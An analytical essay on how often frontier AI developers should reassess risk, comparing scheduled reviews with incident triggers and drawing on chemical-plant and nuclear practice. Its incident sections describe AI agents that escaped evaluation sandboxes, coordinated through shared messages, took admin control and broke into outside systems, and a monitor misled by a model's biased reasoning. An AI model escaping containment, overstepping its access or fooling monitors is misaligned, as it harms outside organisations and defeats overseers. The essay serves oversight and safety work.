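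For a general-purpose model as a whole, it probably shouldn't. The stroke program has one job, and doctors can establish whether a scan showed a stroke. A frontier model has many uses, and the relevant question is often whether it would help someone do something that has never happened. Training a general model to write better code might also teach it to break into computers, whereas retraining the stroke program won't. Attackers also look for ways around a general model's safeguards, a problem the stroke program doesn't face with its patients.

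The idea works better for parts of the system that have a narrow job. For example, a developer could write a plan for the filter for requests about biological weapons. Engineers could retrain the filter whenever they liked, as long as the new version caught every attack in a fixed collection, caught at least as many newly invented attacks as the old version, and ran everywhere the old one did. An outside reviewer would approve these conditions once and supply new attacks for each test, so that engineers couldn't tune the filter to attacks they already knew. The plan wouldn't cover changes to the underlying model, which would still go through the ordinary screening.

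## How incidents and new evidence trigger a reassessment

Unlike a planned change, an incident or a discovery made outside the company has no owner who can describe it in advance. The developer has to notice the event first, then work out which conclusions of its hazard analysis no longer hold.

### From an event to a revised analysis

Suppose the monitor shows that the coding agent downloaded a file from a website that isn't on the gateway's approved list. The agent got there through an approved site that forwards requests to other sites. The file was harmless, so this was a near miss. A full response has six steps:

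1. Someone on the safety team reads the alert and opens an incident record, even though nothing bad happened.
2. An investigator uses the logs to establish what the agent did and whether it had done it before.
3. The team finds the assumption that failed, which is that an agent limited to approved sites can't reach any others.
4. The team looks for other systems that rest on this assumption, and finds that the company's test sandbox uses the same list.
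5. The team makes new recommendations, such as removing every site that forwards requests.
6. The team revises each worksheet row that counts the gateway as a safeguard.

Taking the one site off the list may not end the problem, because the agent could find a different forwarding site the next day. People can easily stop after the investigation, though, because an engineer can make that change in a minute and it seems to solve the problem.

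OSHA's chemical rule covers most of the steps from an incident to a reassessment. It requires employers to investigate every incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. The investigation must begin within 48 hours of the incident. The team must include someone who knows the process and, if a contractor's work was involved, one of the contractor's employees. Its report must list the contributing factors and any recommendations, and the employer must review it with the workers whose jobs it concerns.

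The rule requires a hazard analysis to address earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, but it doesn't expressly require the employer to reopen the analysis when an investigation ends. Employers must keep incident reports for five years, so the next revalidation team can at least read them. A frontier developer that waited for its next scheduled review could test several more models under the same false assumption.

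### Reporting deadlines

Most of the deadlines that apply to AI incidents are for telling a regulator what happened:

| Rule | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report within 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Report within 5 days |
| | A person's death | Report within 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Report within 15 days |
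| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours |

The periods in the European Commission's Code start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and those in SB 53 start when the developer discovers the incident. OSHA's 48-hour period starts when the incident occurs, which works at a plant because a large release is hard to miss.

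SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident fairly narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify unless it involves something else the definition covers, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the EU Code, a developer's first report on an incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The root cause can come later, which is sensible because early explanations are often wrong. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

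A company could meet every one of these deadlines without changing its risk assessment, because the Code deals with reassessment separately. A serious incident or near miss can be grounds for updating the Model Report, so a near miss can require a reassessment even when it doesn't require an incident report. The Code sets no fixed deadline for that update. A firmer rule would give developers two weeks to list the assumptions that an incident has put in doubt and the work they have stopped because of it, though the full reassessment could take longer.

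### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a test called ExploitGym. It switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes three earlier occasions when people at the company saw agents getting around restrictions:

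| Date | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July incident didn't know about the messages |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the same service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
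| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed the day before | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known route, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

A 48-hour rule wouldn't have helped much, because OpenAI's staff did investigate the June and July alerts, and they found and fixed the problem with the service. But they didn't reconsider the assumption behind the whole test, that the sandbox would hold agents trying to get out. Three events in about six weeks were strong evidence against that assumption, but no single person seems to have known about all three.

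OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its shorter account from the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, since the responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

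Two more assumptions failed. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they shared tools and stolen credentials. It had also given them tasks that might have no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. An evaluator would normally record an unsolved task as a zero. Here, the agents kept searching for another way to get the answers to unsolved tasks, and some decided that Hugging Face might have them.

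### What OpenAI checked before resuming

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym after investigating the 19 July alert. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that caused most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

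Other work resumed under new conditions. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the breach, OpenAI now requires a monitor on the model's written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. No such monitor ran on the July tests. OpenAI found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

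An alert also has to lead to action, which didn't happen on 27 June. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is probably the most useful change. The June run continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it, but the same uncertainty would now be a reason to pause.

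OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation, who must respond, and who can approve a restart. These behaviours include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so a near miss like the one in May should now require escalation.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page outside analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the warnings in May and June and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The reviewers could explain how the agents behaved but weren't in a position to judge why the company had let the tests continue, which is what a hazard analysis team would most need to know.

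OpenAI's action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response. It doesn't include a revised risk rating for the models involved or a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company was already rewriting. The model behind most of the breach was never meant for release, so it would not normally have had a system card to correct. OpenAI made many changes after July, but outsiders can't compare its view of the risk before and after.

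### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved in the breach. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for similar incidents, although it had received no alert. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in 141,006 runs where Claude could have reached the internet, there were three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious one, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

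The failed assumption was that the test environment had no internet connection. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environment, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the connection open. Anthropic's instructions also told the models they had no internet access, so a model that came across a real company's website had some reason to think it was part of the exercise. The same false assumption left the environment connected and misled the model about what it found online, much as one stuck gauge disabled both safeguards on the tank.

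Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By 31 August, internal and external tests were running again under new conditions described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new filter monitors Anthropic's internal tests and blocks an action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. Outside partners must verify the network settings before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that there is no internet access, because an instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

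The company also looked beyond the tests that had gone wrong. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. OpenAI could have benefited from a similarly wide check in early July.

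Anthropic's first AI-assisted search missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, the company found a set of overlooked runs containing a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The original search had covered the runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, but a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents.

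### When the first explanation is wrong

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this view in a later, longer assessment. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task.

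The change came partly from rerunning the models from various points in the original transcripts. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, the company had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran that model, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original result may have been luck.

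The two explanations require different remedies. If the models were only misinformed, a sealed sandbox and accurate instructions would be enough. If they discount evidence that stands in the way of a task, the problem could appear in places without a sandbox. Anthropic considers this unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. But the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, and better isolation wouldn't have addressed it because the test had deliberately given the model internet access.

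Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but its tests found that a new monitor that reads transcripts after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's biased reasoning led this monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. A hazard analysis should therefore not treat a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as fully independent of the model.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic revised a published risk assessment, raising its misalignment rating in the August Risk Report because of incidents in cyber tests. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company hadn't yet reviewed the UK institute's transcripts when the report came out. It also hadn't yet changed its explanation of its own incidents. There was no cyber rating for the incidents to change, as ai.rud.is notes. The later findings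 are a good reason to reconsider the misalignment rating without waiting for the next Risk Report.

Anthropic has added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but 30% would be hard to accept in any system with internet access.

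METR's agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asks whether Anthropic will pause comparable training runs or deployments until METR has finished. Pausing them all for that long would be hard to justify now that the tests have several new safeguards. Anthropic could still say in advance which findings would make it stop again, so that METR's conclusions have a definite consequence.

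### Events that nobody noticed

Triggers depend on someone noticing them, and in several of the 2026 cases this took much longer than any reporting deadline:

| Event | Date | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August or later | At least 6 months |
| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
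| OpenAI agent reaches non-public Medicare files | 18 June | August | At least 6 weeks |
| OpenAI agents return to the internet after the July repairs | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |

The files in the third case belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. At least 44 of those days passed before the company knew about the event, and at least 10 passed afterwards. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an event could have shortened only the second period.

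Developers can respond quickly once they learn of a problem. In another case from Anthropic's August report, an access path to some of its models stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview was available through it without filters for biological requests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A faster response would have barely reduced the total exposure, but a weekly check for such paths could have cut it by more than half.

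The best remedy is to search old logs on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. Anthropic found its April incident in two days once it decided to look, and it could have looked in May. This only works if the logs still exist. A company that deletes them after 60 days could not have found an April incident in late July. The EU Code notes that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. Developers should also record how long each incident went undetected, since a long average delay suggests that there are others they haven't found.

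### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. At that point, nobody seems to have asked whether OpenAI's agents might be the attackers, although the company had found agents in control of one of its own services less than two weeks earlier.

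Under the EU Code, outside evidence can be grounds for updating a Model Report. This evidence includes a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model", which may belong to another developer. It also includes developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations for real-world use or materially improve the best available testing methods. An incident with a similar model can also require a developer to reassess its own safety framework as a whole.

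Anthropic's search shows how broadly developers should interpret "similar". Anthropic checked whether any of its supposedly sealed tests had reached the internet. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw in a particular software service, while Anthropic's models went through a connection that was already open. If Anthropic had only checked whether it used the same service, it could have concluded that it had no problem. After another company's incident, a team should identify the assumption that failed and find every place where its own analysis relies on it.

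New ways of drawing out a model's abilities can undermine an analysis even when there has been no incident. Suppose the coding agent solved 5 of 100 network break-in tasks in March, and the team concluded that it couldn't get past the gateway. In June, a researcher publishes a prompting method that raises a comparable model's score from 5 to 40. The March score no longer supports the team's conclusion, even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should rerun the test with the new method on this agent and on any other model it cleared using the old method.

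A developer can't repeat the whole analysis for every published jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), but it can check each one against its written assumptions. If the analysis assumes that a filter stops 95% of attacks, the team should add the jailbreak and some variations to its test set and measure the filter again. If the result is below 95%, the team should reopen every scenario that depends on the filter. Otherwise, it can log the jailbreak and move on, as long as it also tests the filter against the whole log from time to time, since an attacker can combine several methods that each fail alone.

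Outside evidence can also arrive late, because the EU Code lets a developer delay an independent evaluator's publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. The delay gives the developer about six weeks to repair a weakness before attackers read about it, but it also keeps the finding from other developers with the same weakness. The developer could warn them privately as soon as it has confirmed the finding, much as OpenAI reported the flaw it found on 5 July to the software's maker the next day.

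## Fixed intervals and triggers compared

A developer can reassess risk on fixed dates, when particular changes or incidents trigger a reassessment, or both. Fixed dates and triggers differ in what they catch, how long an analysis can stay out of date, what they cost, how much they leave to the developer's judgement, and how easily outsiders can check compliance.

### Coverage, delay and cost

Triggers can stop a bad change before anyone uses it. If the company with the coding agent requires an assessment for every new tool, the safety team looks at the email account before the agent sends its first message. Without that rule, and with the next scheduled review four months away, the team would not look at the account until the agent had been using it all that time.

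Scheduled reviews catch problems that nobody wrote a trigger for, such as slow drift and mistakes in the original analysis.

A fixed interval also limits how long a conclusion can stay out of date. If a company reviews its analysis every six months and the reviews work, that limit is not much more than six months. If reviews depend on a trigger and nobody notices it, an outdated conclusion can stand indefinitely. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went undetected for at least six months.

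A company can book specialists for a scheduled review months ahead, but some of these reviews will find nothing. Triggered reviews focus effort where something has happened, but they require constant screening for new events and can come in bunches. A new model, a new jailbreak and an incident in the same week all need the same few biology and cyber specialists, and a team with no spare capacity will be tempted to decide that one of the three doesn't count as a trigger.

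### Judgement and outside checks

Deciding whether a trigger has fired can be hard even for people with all the data. Anthropic said, when explaining its 2026 rewrite, that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which was the right way to handle the uncertainty.

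The threshold for automated research has been harder still, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress ran out, models could keep improving at the same pace as before. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. This reasoning is defensible, but outsiders cannot observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

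Anthropic handled a similar problem better in early 2026. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Deciding what counts as "clearly more capable" still takes judgement, but outsiders can at least compare a new model with Opus 4.5 on public tests.

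Fixed dates also leave room for judgement, mostly about the quality of the work. A developer can publish a thin report on time, claim an exemption or lengthen the interval. Exemptions and longer intervals are fairly easy to spot. A thin report is harder to spot, but readers can compare it with the previous one.

Outsiders can see when a developer misses a fixed deadline, but they usually can't see a decision that a trigger hasn't been met. For example, anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes its third Risk Report by 14 February 2027. If the company publishes no separate analysis of an internal model before then, outsiders can't tell whether no model qualified, whether someone considered a model and decided against an analysis, or whether nobody considered the question.

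Developers could fix much of this by keeping a log of the triggers they considered and rejected, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who decided. An auditor could read the log and test a sample of the entries. Even publishing only the number of entries would help, because outsiders could then question a company that released five models and reported no entries.

### A simple model of staleness

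The simple model below illustrates how much the pace of change matters. Its inputs are assumed, since nobody seems to have measured how often changes invalidate a hazard analysis at a plant or an AI developer.

Suppose that invalidating changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, and that a review every *T* months brings the analysis fully up to date. The chance that no such change has arrived *t* months after a review is e<sup>−mt</sup>. Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the analysis is still good, and the rest is the share for which it is stale:

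stale share = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−mT</sup>) / (mT)

The table uses *m* = 0.01 for a slow-changing chemical plant, or one invalidating change every 100 months, and *m* = 0.2 for a frontier developer, or one every five months. Some rows also assume that triggers catch 80% of these changes before release, so the company corrects the analysis in time and only the other 20% make it stale.

| System | Scheduled review | Share caught by triggers | Share of time stale |
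|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Every 5 years | None | 25% |
| Developer | Every 5 years | None | 92% |
| Developer | Every 6 months | None | 42% |
| Developer | Every 3 months | None | 25% |
| Developer | Every 6 months | 80% | 11% |
| Developer | None for 2 years | 80% | 36% |
| Developer | None for 5 years | 80% | 62% |

The stale share depends only on *m* times *T*. The developer's system changes 20 times as fast as the plant's, so it needs a review every three months to match the stale share the plant gets with a review every five years. The plant's 25% stale share doesn't account for management of change, which should catch many changes before they matter.

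Triggers help a lot, but relying on them alone gets riskier over time. Each missed change leaves the analysis out of date until someone happens to look, and the chance of at least one miss keeps growing. The assumed 80% catch rate is also generous, given how long several of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed. If triggers catch only 40% of invalidating changes, the chance of at least one miss within six months is 29% instead of 11%.

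The rows without scheduled reviews are based on the assumption that a triggered assessment covers only the change that set it off. If the team instead re-examines the whole analysis each time, it also finds the changes that earlier triggers missed. The stale share is then 16% instead of 36% over two years, and 18% instead of 62% over five. A company that relies mainly on triggers should therefore have its team look well beyond the triggering change at least once every few assessments.

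Triggers also add assessments, so a fair comparison keeps the total number the same. With these inputs, triggers would correctly prompt about two assessments a year. If false alarms prompted two more, a company with six-monthly reviews would do six assessments a year, and its analysis would be stale 11% of the time. With six scheduled reviews a year and no triggers, it would be stale 18% of the time. Triggered assessments can also be smaller than scheduled ones.

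A developer could estimate its own *m* by counting how many scheduled reviews find at least one conclusion that no longer holds. If seven of ten six-monthly reviews find one, *m* is about 0.2. The true rate would probably be higher, because reviews miss some of these conclusions.

### Choosing the interval

When *mT* is small, the stale share is roughly *mT*/2. If a review costs *C* and each stale month costs *L*, the company's average monthly cost is C/T for reviews plus LmT/2 for staleness. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

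T = √(2C / (Lm))

Suppose a review costs $1 million and each month with an outdated assessment adds $2 million in expected harm. If a change invalidates the assessment once every 100 months on average, the best interval between reviews is ten months. If such changes are four times as frequent, the best interval is five months. The dollar figures are invented, so neither interval is a recommendation. But the best interval shrinks with the square root of the rate of change, so a company facing four times as many changes needs only twice as many reviews.

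The square root also reduces the effect of errors in *L*, which is very hard to estimate for catastrophes. A company that underestimates the harm by a factor of four chooses an interval twice as long as it should. But an underestimate by a factor of 100, which is easily possible for an event that has never happened, makes the interval ten times too long.

The developer pays for the review, but the public would suffer most of the harm. If the developer expects to bear only a quarter of the $2 million, the best interval for the developer is twice as long as the best interval for the public. This is a good reason for regulators to set a maximum interval, even when a developer is competent and honest about its costs.

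### What the model leaves out

Real reviews sometimes miss a stale analysis. If each review has a one-in-five chance of missing it, the developer's six-month figure rises from 42% to 50%.

In 2024, Anthropic decided to test every six months instead of every three. It says in its policy's changelog that the shorter cycle forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In the model, if careful six-monthly reviews miss a tenth of stale analyses and rushed quarterly ones miss half, the stale shares are 46% and 48% respectively, so the longer interval is slightly better. But quarterly reviews would do better if they missed much less than half. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if rushing makes reviews much worse or the time saved makes later tests substantially better. The time saved may well have done so, since testing methods were at an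 early stage in 2024.

Reviews also take time. If a report describes the system as it was a month before publication, the 42% rises to 52%. If readers wait for an outside review that arrives about three months after the coverage date, as METR's review of the misalignment section did, the analysis they rely on is stale 68% of the time.

Changes may come in clusters, for example when a new AI model arrives with new tools and a new monitor. If the same number of changes came in groups of five, the analysis would go stale only once every 25 months on average, and the six-month figure would be 11% even without triggers. But a cluster may do more damage than a single change, and the calculation classes an analysis only as good or stale, so one wrong row in a worksheet counts the same as a missing filter against biological weapons.

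### Risk reports and release dates

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, but its fuller Risk Reports every three to six months. Critics have questioned this schedule because people most want to know whether a new model is safe when it is released.

Part of Anthropic's case is that it wants Risk Reports to be more complete than system cards and to remain applicable for several months. A developer can also make one argument about a group of similar models instead of repeating it for each.

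Some evidence takes longer to gather than a release cycle allows. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, and it says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A trial of a new model therefore can't be finished in time for a report due at that model's launch. Its results can go in a later periodic report, although by then they will concern an older model.

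Periodic reports can also cover models that the company never releases, such as Model 2. Anthropic's reports must at least cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the 2026 policy, had a further reason related to honesty. GovAI explains that the old policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, if the company crossed one of the higher thresholds, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had. Karnofsky sees it as an advantage that a Risk Report can't block anything, whatever its findings.

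The blogger thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this makes the reports more likely to be candid and complete, but he considers the lack of any gate before release the policy's most important omission. He also objects that three to six months is a long time when models come out every two months, and asks how anyone can assess capabilities properly on a schedule that ignores releases.

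He softened this criticism while writing the same article, once he understood that Risk Reports come in addition to system cards and that Anthropic would also analyse significant new models separately. This answers much of the complaint about timing, because a system card can describe the latest change while a Risk Report covers the combined effect of all changes since the previous report. The arrangement still depends on the company recognising which changes are significant.

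As critics complain, Anthropic's policy sets no fixed condition that a model must meet before deployment, but the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve deployment decisions, so the company can't release a model without someone looking at the risk. GovAI and thezvi both suggest involving the board in more decisions. GovAI would consider requiring board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level, and thezvi wants approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for any substantial increase in capabilities. Either requirement would work alongside periodic reports, because the board could base its decision on the latest report and an analysis of what the new model changes.

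GovAI was also concerned that if Anthropic published a report that found the risk unacceptably high and still justified deployment, the public reaction would be weaker than if the company had paused. That seems likely, and it is a drawback of making it easier for companies to report honestly. A reasonable compromise would be for a trigger to require only a prompt assessment, so that people have little reason to deny that it has fired, and for people who didn't write the assessment to decide whether to pause.

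The critics also disagree with Karnofsky about outside review, which the policy requires only at a very high capability level. Karnofsky considers such reviews high-stakes and experimental. thezvi replies that a report that isn't tied to a launch and can't stop one is a fairly safe place to experiment. The reply is more convincing, although thezvi also worries that outside reviews will come too late to matter. GovAI adds that a firm promise to work with reviewers would encourage suitable organisations to form.

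### Danger before release

METR has argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that its developers didn't intend. Testing just before release comes too late to address these risks, so METR wants developers to test earlier and be more open about what they are building.

Delaney writes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. For this reason, GovAI welcomes Anthropic's coverage of internal models. GovAI also knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

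METR's argument shows that public release is the wrong trigger, but it doesn't show that fixed intervals are better. An internal model first used the day after a report's coverage date could go months before the next report covers it. The most direct remedy would be to assess the model before its first internal use, when thieves, employees and the model itself first have an opportunity to do harm. The periodic report would then cover later changes in how the company uses the model.

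Delaney proposes a single reporting standard for internal use that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. Such a standard could also make more frequent reviews affordable. If sharing the work halved the cost of each review, the square-root formula would shorten a six-month interval to a little over four months.

### Combining dates and triggers

Anthropic combined triggers and fixed intervals in an early version of its policy. According to *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, the company tested models during training if they reached a set threshold, and retested its most capable model every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning. Using both was sensible because fine-tuning can improve a model without using enough computing power to reach the threshold.

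The EU Code uses both a fixed interval and triggers to set when a developer must assess its safety framework. The developer must do so after 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it.

Any rule of this kind needs to specify which reviews restart the 12-month interval. If an incident in month 11 leads a developer to review one part of its framework, and that review counts as the annual assessment, the other parts could go almost two years without one. Only a review of the whole framework should therefore restart the interval.

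The exemption for unchanged models creates a subtler weakness in the Code's rules for Model Reports. A developer that has overlooked a new capability will think that no trigger has fired and that it can skip the six-monthly update, so one mistake disables both protections.

In the staleness model, this exemption could move a developer from the row with six-monthly reviews and triggers, at 11%, towards the rows with triggers alone. Developers should therefore run new tests before confirming that an AI model hasn't changed, instead of relying only on the fact that no trigger has fired.

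A periodic report can also define triggers for its own replacement. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions about sabotage. According to thezvi, the company warned that the findings might not carry over to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. One of its assumptions was that a new model would have no capabilities that seriously undermined the methods used to check Opus 4.6.

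Thezvi thinks the conclusions depended even more on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. If he is right, capability gains should be the main trigger for revisiting them, since an argument that a model can't carry out sabotage can fail with the next model. The list is still a good idea, because readers who see a new release can use it to identify which parts of an old report to stop trusting.

### Keeping a chemical analysis up to date

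Some chemical companies keep what they call an evergreen PHA, revising the affected worksheet rows whenever they approve a change instead of waiting for the next revalidation. The full team still revalidates the analysis at least every five years, as OSHA requires, but should have much less to update.

For the plant in the staleness model, updates that catch 80% of invalidating changes would reduce the stale share from 25% to about 6%. The benefit depends on how complete the company's change records are. At the company with the coding agent, an evergreen analysis based on the log of approved changes would have missed the seven unlogged changes.

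Frequent editing also has risks. One or two people usually make each edit, so the analysis gradually loses the benefit of a whole team. They also look only at the rows that a change obviously affects. If an agent starts running for longer sessions, for example, someone might revise the row on running time but not the row that counts the monitor as a safeguard. After 50 such edits, every row may have a recent date near it even though nobody has read the worksheet from beginning to end.

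AI developers could automate part of this work, because their software already records most changes. A change to the gateway's list of approved sites could reopen every row that counts the gateway as a safeguard, and an engineer would have to confirm each row before the change took effect. The developer should also save dated copies of the analysis. Otherwise an outside reviewer might spend a month on a version that the developer has since rewritten, and nobody could tell which version the reviewer had approved.

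There seems to be no good study of whether evergreen analyses prevent more accidents than five-yearly revalidation alone. The Indonesian study of successive revalidations gives some reason to keep the full-team reviews, but it didn't compare the plants it covered with plants that used evergreen analyses.

### Ten-yearly and continuous review in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have used both approaches for decades. Many countries require a safety review of each plant about every ten years, following guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The review covers the whole plant, including its design, the condition of its equipment, outside hazards such as earthquakes, and how the operator runs it. In France, a reactor's licence has no fixed end date, so the regulator also uses the ten-yearly review to set conditions for continued operation.

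The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't require a ten-yearly review. It relies on inspectors based at the plants, operators' quarterly performance figures, screening of changes, and its power to order improvements when new information warrants them. The NRC has long maintained that this continuous oversight achieves the same aims. A plant's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and a renewal can add 20, but the safety review for renewal concentrates on ageing equipment.

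Neither regular reviews nor new evidence led TEPCO, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, to protect it adequately against a large tsunami before the 2011 accident. Japan had made ten-yearly reviews compulsory in 2003. In 2008, TEPCO's own calculations suggested that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the height the designers had allowed for. TEPCO asked for further study and had not built stronger defences when the tsunami struck three years later. The calculation should have worked as a trigger, but nobody had to act on it by a particular date.

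The accident also exposed a gap in the American approach. In 2012, the NRC told US plants to re-evaluate their earthquake and flood hazards using current methods. At most sites, at least one kind of flood was worse than the original design had assumed. This didn't mean the plants were about to flood, and many had other protections, but continuous oversight had left these assumptions in place for decades. A review every ten years that included outside hazards would have prompted operators to check them.

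An NRC task force recommended requiring nuclear plants to confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years, but the NRC eventually chose an ongoing process for collecting and assessing new information about natural hazards. This should pick up an important new study sooner than a review every ten years would, provided that someone recognises the study's importance. TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, for example, did too little with a very important calculation it already had.

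None of this establishes which approach is safer. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of accident rates, and countries differ in their reactors, operators and natural hazards. There is even less evidence from AI, because Anthropic has published only two Risk Reports and no developer is known to have tested one schedule against another.

A developer could collect better evidence with little effort. For every conclusion it finds to be out of date, it could record when the conclusion stopped holding, when someone noticed, and whether a trigger or a scheduled review led to the discovery. If scheduled reviews kept finding problems that triggers should have caught, the developer would need to improve its triggers before lengthening the interval between reviews.
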